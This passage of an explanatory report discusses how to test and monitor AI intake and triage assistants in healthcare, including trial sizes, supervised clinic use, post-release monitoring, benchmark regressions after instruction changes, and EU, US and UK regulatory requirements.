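The trial with lay users can follow the Oxford trial by measuring what care people choose and including a control group that uses whatever they normally would. Another group could use the same assistant with its questions switched off, to show whether the questions help or only make people more trusting.

A small trial can miss a real difference between groups. If about half of the choices are right and each response comes from a different person, a trial needs roughly 400 responses per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference, and about 1,600 for a five-point one. The Oxford trial had 600 per group.

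The next step is supervised use in a clinic, following rules written in advance for when to stop a chat. The AMIE study is a good model, but testing triage would require two changes. Supervisors should count every correction that affects urgency, even if they let the chat continue, because those corrections are likely to be far more common than stops. Researchers also need a safe way to include emergencies.

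Testers could first run the assistant on the opening words of calls that a nurse has already triaged. This would include real emergencies in patients' own words without affecting anyone's care. The assistant couldn't ask the callers questions, so this would test only its first reply. If those replies look safe, it could then chat with unselected patients, provided that a clinician reads along and can act immediately.

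### After release

Monitoring can find failures that are too rare for a trial to detect. The most useful check is to follow the people whom the assistant told to stay at home or wait, and count how many needed emergency care within a few days. As with Ada in Portugal, an accurate count requires records from every hospital they might use. Clinicians should also read a random sample of chats, including abandoned ones.

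Automatic checks for false statements aren't enough to test an intake assistant, because a reply can contain no false statements and still recommend the wrong level of care. OpenAI says that the share of ChatGPT's health replies flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. That is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the replies recommended the right level of care more often.

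An update can raise an assistant's overall score while making it less safe, even if only the instructions change, so a developer who checks only that score can miss the problem. The short instruction in CARE-Bench raised Claude Haiku 4.5's main score from 44.5 to 63.4, the highest of the 11 models. But the share of urgent cases in which it failed to recommend urgent care rose from 15.7% to 23.5%, and the share in which it failed to recommend any professional care when needed rose from 6.2% to 17.8%.

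Instructions can also help. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a prompt telling the model to identify important missing information and ask focused questions raised the HealthBench Professional scores of all four models tested. The effect of an instruction is hard to predict, so each change to the instructions needs a new test.

Sometimes a model changes without the developer of the intake assistant knowing. The respiratory benchmark tested chatbots through their public websites, where only the model name on the screen could be verified. According to the paper, the exact version, hidden instructions and safety settings can change without users seeing it. An intake service that relies on another company's model should use a fixed version if the supplier offers one, and otherwise repeat the matched cases on a schedule.

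Each retest should list the emergencies that the old version caught and the new one missed, because an average score can hide them. Some test cases should stay private, in case the public ones end up in a model's training data. CARE-Bench holds back about half of its final test cases for this reason.

### What laws and reporting guidelines ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after release. The Act also requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people. Garbled or contradictory patient messages contain such errors and inconsistencies, but the Act does not prescribe a test with deleted facts or added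 noise. The Act as adopted applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for a group of high-risk uses that includes triage, so developers should check which date is in force.

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device depends on the software's intended use. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software, but only if it advises healthcare professionals, so an assistant that gives patients a disposition can't rely on that exemption. The FDA also lets manufacturers of AI devices seek advance approval for planned changes and the tests they will run after each one. The matched cases would fit well among those tests.

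In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose. The NHS clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require manufacturers and the organisations that use their products to record hazards and show how they have controlled them. A patient omitting a decisive symptom is clearly one such hazard, but the standards leave the choice of tests to the people responsible.

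Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose but don't set a minimum standard for performance. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies of language models in healthcare, CHART (2025) covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, and DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early clinical use of AI decision support. DECIDE-AI is the most relevant here because it recommends that researchers report how they handled missing or low-quality input. None of these rules and guidelines seems to require developers to test how an assistant responds when a decisive fact is removed from a case.

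### Whether testing delays useful tools

Testing takes time, and people need advice in the meantime. The AMIE clinic study took about seven months, and the models in the Oxford trial were out of date by the time its results were published. If every update had to pass through all five stages, patients would always be using old models, and some would suffer harm that a newer model might have prevented.

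This is a good reason not to repeat the whole sequence for every update, but a weak reason to skip the early stages. Cai and colleagues collected all 900 urology responses in one day, and collecting the 900 responses in the respiratory study took two weeks. Writing and checking the cases takes longer, but a developer does most of that work once and can reuse the cases after each update. The developer could reserve the trial with lay users and the supervised stage for a first release, a new group of patients or a change in what the assistant is allowed to do.

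How much patients lose by waiting also depends on what they would use otherwise. The chatbots in the Oxford trial did not improve people's choice of care, so a year's delay would have made little difference to their users' triage. Ada did improve people's decisions in the German trial, so delaying a tool like that would deprive patients of a real benefit. Without a test, nobody can tell whether a new tool would improve decisions.

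People already use general-purpose chatbots, so holding back a well-tested intake assistant may send them to a chatbot that nobody has tested for triage. This supports an early, supervised release for an assistant that has passed the first two stages, but it doesn't justify skipping those stages. Skipping them is especially hard to justify if a health service will offer the assistant as the usual route to care, because patients will reasonably assume that someone has checked what happens when they forget to mention something important.
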